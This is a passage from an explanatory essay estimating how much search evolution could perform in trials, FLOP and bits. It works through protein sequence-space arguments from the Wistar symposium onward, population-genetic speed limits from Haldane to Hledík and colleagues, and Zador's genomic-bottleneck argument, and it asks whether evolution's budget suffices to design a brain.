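Even within our own lineage, natural selection did not specifically target intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which it was inefficient as a search for intelligence. Immune systems and parasites kept evolving against each other. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, each time killing another organism. Smarter animals often needed more energy or grew more slowly, and where most animals died young, they had little time to benefit from learning. Cotra adds that food and space determined population sizes, which were probably far larger than a search for intelligence needed, and that luck had a large effect on which animals survived, so lightning could kill a clever ape before it passed on its genes.

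Shulman and Bostrom raise this because an engineer could avoid much of the waste. They think the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, with hardly any basis for choosing among these figures. The same waste is a problem for anyone who believes that evolution got to the brain by sheer quantity of trials, because it means that fewer trials had anything to do with brains. If one death in a million depended on how well a nervous system worked, then the $6 \times 10^{31}$ animals provided only $6 \times 10^{25}$ trials in which the quality of the nervous system mattered. Nobody has measured the true fraction, and it must have varied between species.

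All of these estimates start from the computation evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt also report a proposal by Jennifer Lin to work out instead how many possible brain architectures evolution had to choose among and how much computation it would take to search them. The upper limit would be trying every one. Lin gives no figure. A comparison of that kind requires a number of candidates, which only the first four rows below include.

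| Estimate | Size | Unit | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells that have ever lived (Crockford) | $10^{39}$ to $10^{40}$ | candidates | how many cells a tonne of carbon supported in the distant past |
| Creatures that have ever lived (Baum, in Shulman and Bostrom) | $10^{30}$ to $10^{40}$ | candidates | what counts as a creature |
| Animals since the first neurons, from Cotra's nematodes | $6 \times 10^{31}$ | candidates | population, generation time and deaths before adulthood |
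| Human lineage over ten million years | about $5 \times 10^{12}$ | candidates | past population sizes, and whether earlier ancestors should count |
| DNA copied as cells divide | $3 \times 10^{45}$ to $3 \times 10^{46}$ | letters | number of cells |
| All DNA transcribed at once (Landenmark and colleagues) | $1.6 \times 10^{39}$ | letters per second | share of DNA in use, probably tiny |
| Evolution anchor (Cotra) | $10^{41}$ | FLOP | number of nematodes, and operations per synapse |
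| Simulating all neurons (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | $3 \times 10^{41}$ to $4 \times 10^{51}$ | FLOP | how detailed a model of the neuron to use |
| Landauer limit with deductions (Erdil) | $10^{45}$ | FLOP | size of each deduction |
| Efficiency of the human body or brain (Ahuja and Schmidt) | $2 \times 10^{40}$ or $6 \times 10^{40}$ | FLOP | deductions that the text does not explain |
| All captured carbon at the brain's efficiency | $2 \times 10^{44}$ | FLOP | operations per joule in a brain |
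| Simulating molecules (Meandering Moose) | $10^{60}$ | FLOP | cost per atom, and whether such detail matters |

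## How large an exponential search would that budget have covered?

As with the switches of a silent lock, a budget of $B$ trials covers an exhaustive search over about $\log_2 B$ bits. The $6 \times 10^{31}$ animals that have lived since the first neurons would have covered

$$\log_2 (6 \times 10^{31}) \approx 106 \text{ bits},$$

on the generous assumption that no two of them tested the same genotype. Even if we count each of the evolution anchor's $10^{41}$ FLOP as a trial, the search extends only to 136 bits.

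Each letter of DNA has four possible values, or two bits, so we can also express these budgets as the longest DNA sequence that an exhaustive search could get exactly right.

| Budget | Trials | Bits covered | Letters of DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes and humans, last ten million years | $5 \times 10^{12}$ | 42 | 21 |
| Animals since the first neurons | $6 \times 10^{31}$ | 106 | 53 |
| All cells that have ever lived | $10^{40}$ | 133 | 66 |
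| Evolution anchor, each operation counted as a trial | $10^{41}$ | 136 | 68 |
| Every operation the observable universe could have performed | $10^{120}$ | 399 | 199 |

A budget a thousand times larger adds only ten bits to the size of an exhaustive search. The choice of neuron model, which changed the estimate of the computation needed to simulate evolution by ten orders of magnitude, adds 33 bits. The differences between estimates of evolution's budget therefore hardly matter for exhaustive search.

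The last row comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002). A theorem of quantum mechanics limits the number of elementary operations a system can perform per second to a fixed multiple of its energy. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter within the distance light has had time to travel, using a density of $10^{-27}$ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of $10^{10}$ years. The result is at most about $10^{120}$ operations since the big bang. He also estimated, erring on the high side, that all the computers people had built by 2001 had performed about $2 \times 10^{31}$ operations, which is worth 104 bits. Turning the entire universe into a computer and running it since the beginning of time would thus add fewer than 300 bits. (A quantum computer can search a list in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, which could double the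 total to about 800.)

The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. Carl Sagan put the odds of assembling one person's genome at random at one in $10^{2,000,000,000}$, according to Carrier's (2000) survey of similar calculations, *Bad Science, Worse Philosophy*. Sagan's point was that genomes don't arise that way, because selection preserves small improvements.

Natural selection also didn't have to find one particular genome. If $M$ of the $2^k$ candidates would do, blind search needs only about $2^k/M$ trials, so the effective size of the search is

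$$k - \log_2 M \text{ bits}.$$

Whether a blind search of a given size is likely to succeed depends only on the fraction of candidates that work. A blind search by $6 \times 10^{31}$ animals would have a fair chance of producing a brain if about one genome in $6 \times 10^{31}$ produced one. That would be the fraction if a brain required 53 particular DNA letters and the other three billion could be anything. A typical gene has about a thousand letters, so 53 would not specify even one gene if every letter mattered.

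### Exponential costs can be small, and polynomial costs large

So far the cost has doubled with every added bit, but a problem can be intractable even if its cost grows much more slowly. A cost of $1.01^n$ is also exponential, but it doubles only when $n$ increases by about 70. A cost of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ grows more slowly than any true exponential but still outgrows every polynomial. The table gives the largest problem that each budget covers under five formulas, the first three intractable and the last two tractable.

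| Cost | Largest $n$ with $6 \times 10^{31}$ steps | Largest $n$ with $10^{41}$ steps | Largest $n$ with $10^{120}$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^n$ | about 106 | about 136 | about 399 |
| $1.01^n$ | about 7,350 | about 9,500 | about 27,800 |
| $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ | about 11,100 | about 18,500 | about 159,000 |
| $n^{10}$ | about 1,500 | about 12,600 | $10^{12}$ |
| $n^5$ | about 2.3 million | about 158 million | $10^{24}$ |

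With $10^{41}$ steps, the intractable method that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps can solve larger problems than the tractable one that takes $n^{10}$. Even a method that takes $n^5$ steps exceeds the budget on large problems, since it needs $10^{45}$ steps at $n = 10^9$. For small problems, a slowly growing exponential can take far fewer steps than a polynomial. At $n = 1{,}000$, $1.01^n$ is about 21,000 steps, while $n^5$ is $10^{15}$. The exponential doesn't become the larger of the two until $n$ reaches about 4,200.

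Suppose that $n$ is the six billion bits of the human genome. A search that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would then need about $2^{77,000}$, which is far too many. An exponential search would fit within $10^{41}$ steps only if the number of steps doubled no more than once every 44 million bits. Even some polynomial searches would be too long. The animals could have completed $n^3$ steps, which is about $2 \times 10^{29}$, but not $n^4$, which is about $10^{39}$. So if genome length is the right measure of size, a proof that evolution's search was tractable would not explain how evolution finished it, unless the polynomial was of very low degree.

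Genome length may well be the wrong measure of $n$, because much of the genome could vary without affecting the brain. A few thousand choices about how a brain develops might be a better measure. If $n$ were that small, an intractable search whose number of steps grew like $1.01^n$ would have fit within the budget.

An intractable search could have fallen within evolution's budget only if its effective size was small or its exponent was shallow. A shallow exponent would need explaining. A lock in which 69 of every 70 switches click when set correctly and one is silent takes roughly $1.01^n$ trials to open, because each silent switch doubles the number of combinations to try, while the clicking ones add little work. Proposing that evolution faced an exponential this shallow therefore means proposing that something guided it through nearly all of the problem, which is most of the claim of the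 favourable-landscape reading.

### Eden's proteins at the Wistar symposium

People have compared evolution's budget with the size of its search space for decades, usually for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A chain of 100 has $20^{100}$, or about $10^{130}$, possible sequences, which is 432 bits. With $10^{41}$ trials, evolution could have tried every sequence only up to a length of 31. With Lloyd's figure for the whole universe, the limit would be 92.

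The best-known version of the argument comes from a symposium at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia in April 1966, although Carrier traces similar calculations back to the 1940s and earlier. The symposium grew out of a dispute between mathematicians, physicists and biologists at two picnics in Geneva the previous summer. Moorhead and Kaplan (1967) published the papers and discussions as *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution*.

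Murray Eden, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, considered proteins of up to 250 amino acids, which have about $10^{325}$ possible sequences. To bound the number of protein molecules that had ever existed, he imagined the Earth covered for ten billion years in a layer of cells one centimetre thick and 30 per cent protein, with every molecule replaced once a second. He put the total at $10^{52}$. (His assumptions actually give about $10^{55}$, but the difference is only ten bits, and specifying one of the $10^{325}$ sequences takes more than a thousand.) Every useful protein in the history of life was among this tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

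Eden accepted that evolution had happened. He granted that our being alive amounts to "an existence theorem", since some path must have led here in a limited number of generations. He saw two possible explanations. Either useful proteins are so common that almost any chain has a function, or the space of possible proteins contains regular paths from one useful protein to another. He doubted the first, because known proteins contain their amino acids in similar proportions, whereas a random sample of useful chains ought to vary more. The second was closer to his view, but he thought the paths must come from some undiscovered constraint on which mutations occur, a sort of grammar of the genes.

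The mathematician Marcel Schützenberger went further and compared a genome to a computer program. He reported that randomly changed programs had less than a one in $10^{1000}$ chance of running at all. He argued that biology would need new principles to explain why random changes to a genome do any better.

These arguments mistakenly treated the size of the space as a guide to the difficulty of the search. The number of possible sequences determines how long the search takes only if the search is blind and the useful sequences are scattered. The geneticist Sewall Wright made this point in a written comment, using the game of twenty questions. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of 20 amino acids, so 1,250 questions are enough to identify any protein 250 amino acids long. Wright admitted that selection doesn't work exactly like this, but thought it was much more like the game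 than like typing at random. Fast methods for 2-SAT handle spaces of $2^{1000}$ possibilities and more without checking most of them, though Eden said in discussion that computers could perhaps never work in a space of $2^{300}$.

Eden's evidence against useful proteins being common was also weak. Proteins that share an ancestor will have similar compositions whether or not useful proteins are common, and Eden thought it plausible that the two haemoglobin chains he compared shared an ancestor.

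Schützenberger's comparison was wrong because genomes tolerate small changes far better than the computer programs of 1966 did. The geneticist Richard Lewontin told him that replacing a single amino acid in some enzymes changed, for example, the acidity at which they worked best, without destroying them. When Schützenberger said that fewer than one such change in $10^{100}$ was meaningful, Lewontin replied that this was untrue.

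Creationists have nonetheless used the symposium's arguments ever since. *The Legacy of the Wistar Conference* (2022), a chapter in a book on mathematical anti-evolutionism, rebuts the arguments and describes their influence.

### Maynard Smith's connected network

The plant physiologist Frank Salisbury raised the problem again in *Natural Selection and the Complexity of the Gene* (1969). He reasoned that because the possible sequences vastly outnumber the proteins that could ever have existed, mutation should almost never produce a useful protein, and selection would have nothing to act on.

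Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural Selection and the Concept of a Protein Space*, replied with a word game. The player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a real word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. There are 456,976 four-letter strings, but the player gets from WORD to GENE in four moves without having to look at most of them. The words stand for working proteins, and each change of letter stands for the replacement of one amino acid. Proteins can evolve by selection if the working ones form a network connected by single replacements.

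He gave a condition for this. Let $N$ be the number of proteins that one mutation can produce from a given working protein, and let $f$ be the fraction of those that are at least as good in some environment. A network exists if

$$fN > 1,$$

which means that the average working protein has more than one working neighbour. A chain of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single replacements, since each position could hold any of 19 others. One change to a letter of DNA cannot produce all of these, so Maynard Smith took $N$ to be about 1,000. Working proteins then need to make up only about one in a thousand of a working protein's neighbours. They could be far rarer in the space as a whole, because a sequence that differs from a working protein in one place is much more likely to work than a random one.

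Maynard Smith had published the condition in *Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), four years before the Wistar symposium. By 1970 there was better evidence that proteins satisfy it, because biochemists had found that many amino acid replacements have little or no effect on how a protein works.

The condition removes Salisbury's difficulty and allows evolution to keep moving, but it does not guarantee that evolution will reach any particular protein. It is also weak because it counts a neighbour as working if it would do well in some environment, even one the organism does not live in. Maynard Smith left open whether all existing proteins belong to one network and what fraction of useful proteins evolution can never reach.

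Evolution has to search blindly where the network has a gap. Suppose that the nearest improvement to a protein of 100 amino acids requires $g$ replacements at once, with none of the intermediate forms working. The number of candidates is the number of ways to choose $g$ positions, multiplied by $19^g$. This is about $2 \times 10^{30}$ for $g = 12$, which is less than the number of animals that have lived, and about $3 \times 10^{32}$ for $g = 13$, which is more. So evolution could have crossed a gap of twelve if every animal had carried a different set of replacements in the same gene. But hardly any animal is born with even two new replacements in the same gene, so the gaps that evolution can cross in one jump must be much narrower. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the width of the gap, not with the length of the protein.

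*Percolation in protein sequence space* infers that working proteins must form a connected network, because evolution found them and a random search would almost certainly have failed. This argument resembles the existence proof for minds, but its conclusion is more modest. It concerns where solutions lie relative to one another and doesn't address how the amount of search needed to find them grows.

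### Was protein space small enough to search?

Dryden, Thomson and White (2008) argue in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life* that the relevant space is so much smaller than $10^{130}$ that life may have explored all of it. Many positions in a protein will accept any amino acid of the right general type, and some theoretical work suggests that only two types matter, those that attract water and those that repel it. Only the protein's surface may need to be right, which means about 33 positions in a chain of 100. Many proteins also consist of modules of only about 50 amino acids, which shrinks the space further.

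| What has to be right | Possible sequences | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions, 20 amino acids | $10^{130}$ | 432 |
| 50 positions, 20 amino acids | $10^{65}$ | 216 |
| 100 positions, two types | $10^{30}$ | 100 |
| 33 surface positions, two types | $10^{10}$ | 33 |

Dryden and colleagues then estimate how many sequences life has tried. For an upper limit, they assume $10^{30}$ bacteria with $10^4$ genes each, where every gene is unique and is replaced by a new one every year for four billion years. That makes $4 \times 10^{43}$ sequences, or 145 bits. For a lower limit, they assume $10^9$ species with 1,000 sequences each and get $4 \times 10^{21}$, or 72 bits.

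Neither limit is very reliable. If each cell in Crockford's count had $10^4$ genes, there have been between $10^{43}$ and $10^{44}$ gene copies in total. The upper limit requires a large share of these copies to have been new sequences, but nearly all were unchanged. For the lower limit, Dryden and colleagues say that only one sequence per species changes in each generation, but they mistakenly multiply as if all 1,000 did. Their stated assumptions give $4 \times 10^{18}$, or 62 bits.

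Dryden and colleagues also overstate what the limits cover. They claim that the upper limit includes every chain of 100 made from three types of amino acid, but there are $5 \times 10^{47}$ of these, about 13,000 times the upper limit. The upper limit does cover every chain of 100 made from two types. The lower limit, even without correcting the slip, covers only about one in 300 million of those, which they describe as "not a negligible fraction".

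The case therefore depends on whether two types of amino acid are enough, and experiments give some support for this. *A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins* describes three decades of work on artificial proteins that chemists designed by fixing only the pattern of the two types. The work produced stable, well-folded proteins, a few of which catalysed reactions.

But an enzyme often needs particular amino acids where the reaction happens. If there are ten amino acids of each type, requiring a specific one at a position adds 3.3 bits. A chain of 100 with the right pattern and ten exact positions requires 133 bits, just within the 136 that $10^{41}$ trials would cover. An eleventh exact position would exceed that limit. Whether blind search could have found a given enzyme may therefore depend on a few positions, and the answer will vary between enzymes.

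The chemists who built the artificial proteins think that nature has sampled only a minuscule fraction of the possible sequences, mostly close to a few ancestral ones. This is compatible with Dryden's view of which differences matter, since life could have tried a tiny fraction of the individual sequences but a large fraction of the broad types. It is harder to reconcile with Dryden and colleagues' further conclusion that chance plays no role at the molecular level, so evolution would produce similar proteins if it ran again. That would require life to have tried nearly all the broad types, and only their upper limit comes close to allowing this.

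Maynard Smith's reply to Salisbury is better supported than the other, because it doesn't need the sequence space to be small. Protein engineers rely on the same idea. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* explains that they start from a protein that already does the desired job a little and look for improvements among its neighbours, since nobody could make all $10^{390}$ sequences of length 300. Unlike evolution, engineers choose what to select for, but their method would still fail if working proteins had no working neighbours.

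A connected network does not help explain the first working molecules, however, because there was nothing yet to start from. Maynard Smith therefore treated the origin of life as a separate problem. Either blind search must have been feasible at that stage, or chemistry must have favoured the right molecules. According to Carrier, Salisbury himself thought that random chemistry across the whole universe had a good chance of producing a self-copying molecule of up to 141 letters. A molecule that long requires a 282-bit search, which is more than Earth's organisms could have covered by trial and error but less than Lloyd's limit.

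## How much did selection have to find, and how fast can it find it?

Selection keeps mutations that help, and later mutations can add to them. With this cumulative selection, the number of trials needed to find $k$ bits can grow roughly in proportion to $k$, as it does for a lock whose switches click when set correctly. In a blind search, the number would grow as $2^k$, and all the animals that have ever lived could have found only about 106 bits.

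Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, work out how long such a search takes. They imagine someone guessing a word of $L$ letters, each from an alphabet of $K$. A guesser who starts afresh after every failure needs $K^L$ rounds on average. Suppose instead that after each round the guesser learns which letters are right and keeps them. Each wrong letter then has a $1/K$ chance of coming right in the next round, so after $r$ rounds about $L(1 - 1/K)^r$ letters are still wrong. That number falls below one when $r$ is about $K \ln L$. More exactly, the average number of rounds is very close to

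$$\frac{\ln L + 0.577}{\ln\left(\frac{K}{K-1}\right)} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

In Wilf and Ewens's example, the letters stand for genes. A species with a million births a year gets about 250 new mutations in each of its 20,000 genes, and Wilf and Ewens guess that one in 10,000 is an improvement. Each gene therefore has about a one in 40 chance of improving in a given year, so $K = 40$ and $L = 20{,}000$. The formula gives about 414 rounds, compared with $40^{20{,}000}$, or about $10^{32{,}041}$, for the guesser who starts afresh. They print 390, which leaves out the smaller terms, and $10^{34{,}040}$, which looks like a slip. So few rounds are needed because each one includes a new guess at every wrong letter. The total number of single-letter guesses is about $KL$, or 800,000, and is proportional to the length of the word.

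The result depends on each position being able to improve on its own. Suppose instead that letters only help in pairs, so a right letter without its partner brings no benefit and the guesser loses it. Each pair then behaves like one letter from an alphabet of 1,600, and the search takes about 15,700 rounds. If letters only help in groups of ten, it takes nearly $10^{17}$ rounds. Wilf and Ewens defend the assumption by pointing out that a species doesn't lose a better gene for the eye when it acquires a better gene for the liver. Such independence is plausible for eyes and livers, but less obviously so for two genes that build the same brain circuit.

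### The cost of replacing a gene

Wilf and Ewens count only the wait for favourable mutations. They treat each one as if it took over the species immediately, so the species in their example would replace about 500 genes in the first year. But a favourable mutation spreads because its carriers leave more descendants, which takes many generations.

In 1957, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that replacing one version of a gene with a better one often takes about 30 times as many deaths as there are organisms in a generation. Unless selection is very intense, its strength hardly affects this total, because stronger selection finishes sooner but kills more in each generation. If selection kills a tenth of every generation, a replacement takes 300 generations, which was Haldane's estimate for evolution at its ordinary pace. Replacing 20,000 genes one after another would then take six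 million generations.

Haldane counted gene replacements, not bits. If each replacement sets one letter of DNA, his rate is at most two bits every 300 generations.

Later biologists thought Haldane had overestimated how many deaths it takes to replace a gene. Darlington compared six hypothetical cases and found that replacement takes fewer deaths when, for example, it happens through a few large changes, but still so many that complex organisms never finish adapting. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane’s dilemma applies only to hard selection* makes a more basic objection, that the dilemma arises only when an organism's survival depends on its own genotype, whatever its rivals are like. Under soft selection, the environment supports a fixed number of organisms, and the better competitors take the places. Most of the young would have died anyway, so the same deaths can help to replace many genes at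 once.

### How many bits can a population gain per generation?

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, expressed the cost of selection in bits. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the genes would have come about by chance. A version of a gene carried by a fraction $p$ of the population has a probability $p$ of taking over by luck alone. If selection makes the takeover certain, the population gains $-\log_2 p$ bits. The rate of gain is

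$$\frac{L_e}{\ln 2}\ \text{bits per generation},$$

where $L_e$ is the fitness that the population loses while replacements are under way. Kimura used $L_e = 0.199$, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation, and estimated that animals had gained about $10^8$ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

These bits measure improbability, and they can exceed what the DNA stores. A mutation that starts as one copy in a million and is sure to take over adds 20 bits by this definition, but it changes only one letter of DNA, which can store at most two bits. If that were typical, Kimura's $10^8$ bits would correspond to about five million letters.

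Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit that he first published in 1995. If a mating pair has $N$ offspring on average, the long-term gain is less than about

$$\log_2 (N/2)\ \text{bits per generation}.$$

Worden measures information by how far selection has narrowed the range of observable traits. A species in which half the individuals have blue eyes and half brown gains one bit by becoming entirely blue-eyed. In a stable population, two of each couple's $N$ offspring replace their parents. With four offspring, selection can discard half the candidates, which yields one bit. With sixteen, it can discard seven-eighths, which yields three. This total covers all traits, so he expects the brain to have gained less than one bit per generation.

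In 1999, the physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion, which Worden quotes and disputes. MacKay's model has a genome of $G$ bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. Since the genomes start random, fitness varies around its average by about $\sqrt{G}/2$, and keeping the top half raises the average by about $0.4\sqrt{G}$. In a sexual population, recombination then shuffles the survivors' genomes and restores the variation, so the next generation can gain nearly as much. Asexual offspring are almost copies of their parents, so the variation soon runs out and the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With $G = 10^8$, sex raises the limit to on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

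Worden calls this model absurd, mainly because it adds up the effects of separate genes. Fitness is more like a product, he argues, since a chain of chemical reactions stops if any of its enzymes fails. But multiplication alone isn't enough to support his limit, because ranking organisms by a product of many factors gives the same survivors as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms, unless some factor is zero. His example of protein folding is better, because whether one amino acid helps can depend on many others. He is also right that good mutations must arise before they can spread, whereas MacKay's population starts with half its bits already good.

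Worden's own illustration has the opposite fault, because it assumes that each improvement has to wait for the one before. He considers a new sense organ that requires 40 bits and evolves in ten stages of four bits. Each stage raises fitness by 2 per cent and takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so the ten stages take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. If the ten improvements were independent, a sexual population could spread them all in the same 130 generations, along with hundreds of others.

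Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general bound that explains why the earlier results disagree. They compare the probabilities of a population's possible states with selection and without it, and measure the difference in bits. If many replicate populations would all evolve the same letter at some site, the letter can carry up to two bits. If they would end up with letters at random, it carries none. The gain in one generation is at most

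$$kN\langle C\rangle, \qquad C = \sum_g x_g \hat{w}_g \log_2 \hat{w}_g,$$

where $N$ is the population size, $x_g$ is the share of the population with genotype $g$, and $\hat{w}_g$ is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. The brackets denote an expected value, and $k$ is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction. $C$ measures how unequally organisms reproduce. If half of them leave twice the average number of offspring and the rest leave none, $C$ is one bit.

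The factor $kN$ arises because the population draws that many parents in each generation, and each draw can contribute up to $C$ bits. Under strong selection on one gene, all the draws favour the same version and provide mostly the same information, so the population may gain only one bit per unit of $C$. Kimura and Worden derived their limits for this case. With weak selection spread over many genes, the gain per unit of $C$ can be $N$ times larger.

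Hledík and colleagues also simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each of which had a good and a bad version. Each good version gave an advantage of only 1 per cent, but selection maintained 88 bits of information. This means individuals had the good version of about two-thirds of their genes instead of half. Fewer than one random genome in $10^{26}$ would have that many good versions. The population reached this level within 5,000 generations, after testing at most 200,000 individuals.

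If a sexual species has an effective population of 10,000 and $C$ is 0.03, the bound allows 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues calculate that at that rate the species could accumulate $6 \times 10^8$ bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was strong and changing conditions can reverse earlier adaptations. Real populations may stay far below the bound.

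The table applies each rate to $10^8$ generations, Worden's estimate for the half-billion years in which animals have had brains.

| Limit | What it counts | Rate per generation | Total over $10^8$ generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | genes replaced | 1/300 | about 330,000 genes |
| Kimura | improbability of the changes | 0.29 bits | $2.9 \times 10^7$ bits |
| Worden, four offspring per pair | narrowing of observable traits | 1 bit | $10^8$ bits |
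| MacKay, asexual | good bits in the genome | about 1 bit | $10^8$ bits |
| MacKay, sexual, $G = 10^8$ | good bits in the genome | about $10^4$ bits | whole model genome, within tens of thousands of generations |
| Hledík and colleagues, with the values above | departure from evolution without selection | 600 bits | $6 \times 10^{10}$ bits, more than the human genome can store |

### Can selection keep what it has found?

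Mutations also destroy information, and selection has to remove them. Hledík and colleagues report an old estimate that selection can maintain only about $1/\mu$ functional letters, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate per letter. For a human rate of about $10^{-8}$, the limit is about $10^8$ letters, or 25 megabytes. Commenters on the online essay *Surely the cumulative power of natural selection is beyond human intelligence?* discuss a claim that the meaningful part of human DNA must fit into 25 megabytes. One objects that the claim wrongly equates eliminating half the possibilities with storing a bit.

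Simulations are also evidence against the limit. An addendum to a related essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, describes a program in which each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half survived. Its results did not match the claimed bound, and when Wei Dai rewrote the program, the information that selection could maintain grew as $1/\mu^2$. This agrees with Hledík and colleagues' formula for weak selection in large recombining populations.

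### How much information does the genome hold?

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, so one of the two copies each person carries can store 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The best general compression methods shrink a genome by about 25 per cent, to 4.7 billion bits. But capacity is only one meaning of "information", as Dynomight points out in *How Much Information is in DNA?* Dynomight proposes instead measuring the shortest DNA that would still produce a person with the same body and abilities. This is closer to what selection had to find, but nobody knows how short that DNA is.

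Most of the genome probably does not need to be exactly as it is. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, say that in at least 7 per cent of it, small changes typically reduce fitness. Hledík and colleagues put the share under detectable selection below 15 per cent. At two bits per letter, 7 to 15 per cent of the genome is 430 to 930 million bits.

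Counting the letters under selection can overestimate how much information evolution has put into a genome, because several sequences may do the same job. It can also underestimate it, because selection too weak to detect may act on many more letters. Peck and Waxman give an extreme case of overestimation, a model in which every letter affects every other. In this model, a genome of five million letters stops evolving after about 17 improvements, because any further change would be harmful. Every letter is then under selection, so the count gives ten million bits, although nearly the whole sequence is still random.

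No one has directly measured the brain's share. Most genes are active both in the brain and elsewhere in the body, so it isn't clear how to divide them up. Worden supposes for illustration that brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation, and arrives at an upper limit of ten million bits for the design of any animal's brain. That figure comes from his speed limit, so it can't be used to check whether evolution was fast enough.

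### A genome too small for the brain's wiring

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome with the connections it would have to describe. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits, so listing all $10^{14}$ connections would take

$$37 \times 10^{14} = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}.$$

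That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. (Zador says at least six orders of magnitude, as does *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which rounds the wiring down to $10^{15}$ bits.) The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has room for a list of all the worm's connections, which could be specified in about 58,000 bits.

Zador concludes that the human genome must contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of its connections. A short rule can determine a lot of wiring. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size. The cortex may consist largely of copies of one basic circuit, which experience then adjusts.

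This greatly reduces what selection had to find. Even at 600 bits per generation, selection could not have supplied $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits in $10^8$ generations. But compact rules are not necessarily easy to find, and experiments with artificial neural networks have had mixed results. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes compressing a network's connections into a much smaller artificial "genome", which can produce a network that performs well without further training. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, tried to learn both a small set of rules for adjusting connections and which connections should use each rule. This was hard to optimize, and their networks performed poorly.

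The physicist Eric Baum had argued in *What Is Thought?* (2004) that the mind runs on a compact program in the DNA, and that its compactness explains why people generalize so well from little experience. As Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, recounts, Baum put the length of the program at about 80 million bits and the number of creatures evolution had tried at about $10^{35}$. Exhaustive search would use up that many trials at little more than 100 bits, so evolution must have used a much more efficient method. Baum considers a hypothetical one that finds the best program of $n$ bits in $n^4$ trials, which for 80 million bits is

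$$(8 \times 10^7)^4 \approx 4 \times 10^{31}.$$

This is less than his $10^{35}$ and just under the $6 \times 10^{31}$ animals estimated from nematodes, but far more than the $6 \times 10^{20}$ individuals our own line of descent could have provided, even on generous assumptions. Those individuals would be enough for a method that takes $n^2$ trials but not for one that takes $n^3$.

Baum suggests that evolution's method resembles hill climbing, which makes small changes to a working solution and keeps those that help, but he does not show that it takes $n^4$ trials or any other particular number. Hill climbing is fast because it tests each change against everything already in place, but it may never find the best program. He adds that evolution may have improved its own method. For example, the gene *ey* works roughly as an instruction to build an eye, so once it existed, a single mutation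 could move or repeat a whole eye.

### Do the numbers add up?

At one bit per generation, $10^8$ generations supply $10^8$ bits. That is enough for Baum's 80 million but only a tenth to a quarter of the 430 to 930 million bits in the DNA under selection. The billions of microbial generations before the first animals add little, because a bacterial genome of 3.2 million letters can store only 6.4 million bits. But the gap is not serious. One generation a year would give about 500 million generations since brains appeared. The count of DNA under selection also includes duplicated genes, and a single duplication adds thousands of letters but little new information. The gap also disappears at a small fraction of the rate that Hledík and colleagues allow.

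Haldane's rate fits least well, because it allows only 330,000 replacements, while 7 per cent of the genome contains 220 million letters. But many of those letters may not have needed replacing since the Cambrian, and his critics have good reasons to think his rate is too low.

Worden's limit is lower for the part of the brain that is distinctively human. He dates its rapid growth to the last two million years, or 100,000 generations of 20 years. (He prints 10,000, apparently a slip.) At a tenth of a bit per generation, selection could have added 10,000 bits to the brain's design. That is a thousandth of his limit for the whole brain. It is still far more than the 42 bits that every ape and human of the last ten million years could have covered by exhaustive search. He infers that human brains mostly contain more of the circuits that other primates have. Zador likewise sees no evidence that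 human brains use any principle of neurobiology that mouse brains don't.

Worden also uses his limit to reject the proposal, by Noam Chomsky and others, that language began with a single genetic change less than 200,000 years ago. He calculates that if the change required 24 bits and the population was about $2^{13}$ people, the chance that someone had it was $2^{13} \times 2^{-24}$, or about one in 2,000. That is far above the one-in-a-billion chance below which he says one can dismiss an event. If each of the 10,000 generations in those 200,000 years had produced new combinations, the change would have happened about five times.

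These rates limit how fast selection can spread or store useful changes when they are available. They don't measure how often a genome has a useful change within reach. The number of bits in a solution also doesn't determine how hard it is to find. Suppose a lock has 80 million switches, one for each bit of Baum's program. Opening it takes at most 80 million flips if you can tell whether each switch is set correctly, but up to $2^{80{,}000{,}000}$ trials if you can only tell whether the lock opens.

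## Is designing a mind an intractable problem for evolution too?

Evolution's search is harder if the best setting for one part of a brain depends on many other parts. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) use complexity theory to study how much harder in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*. They treat designing a mind as a computational problem that evolution has to solve, and prove that the problem is NP-hard under three popular theories of the mind. Iris van Rooij, a co-author, later worked on the Ingenia theorem.

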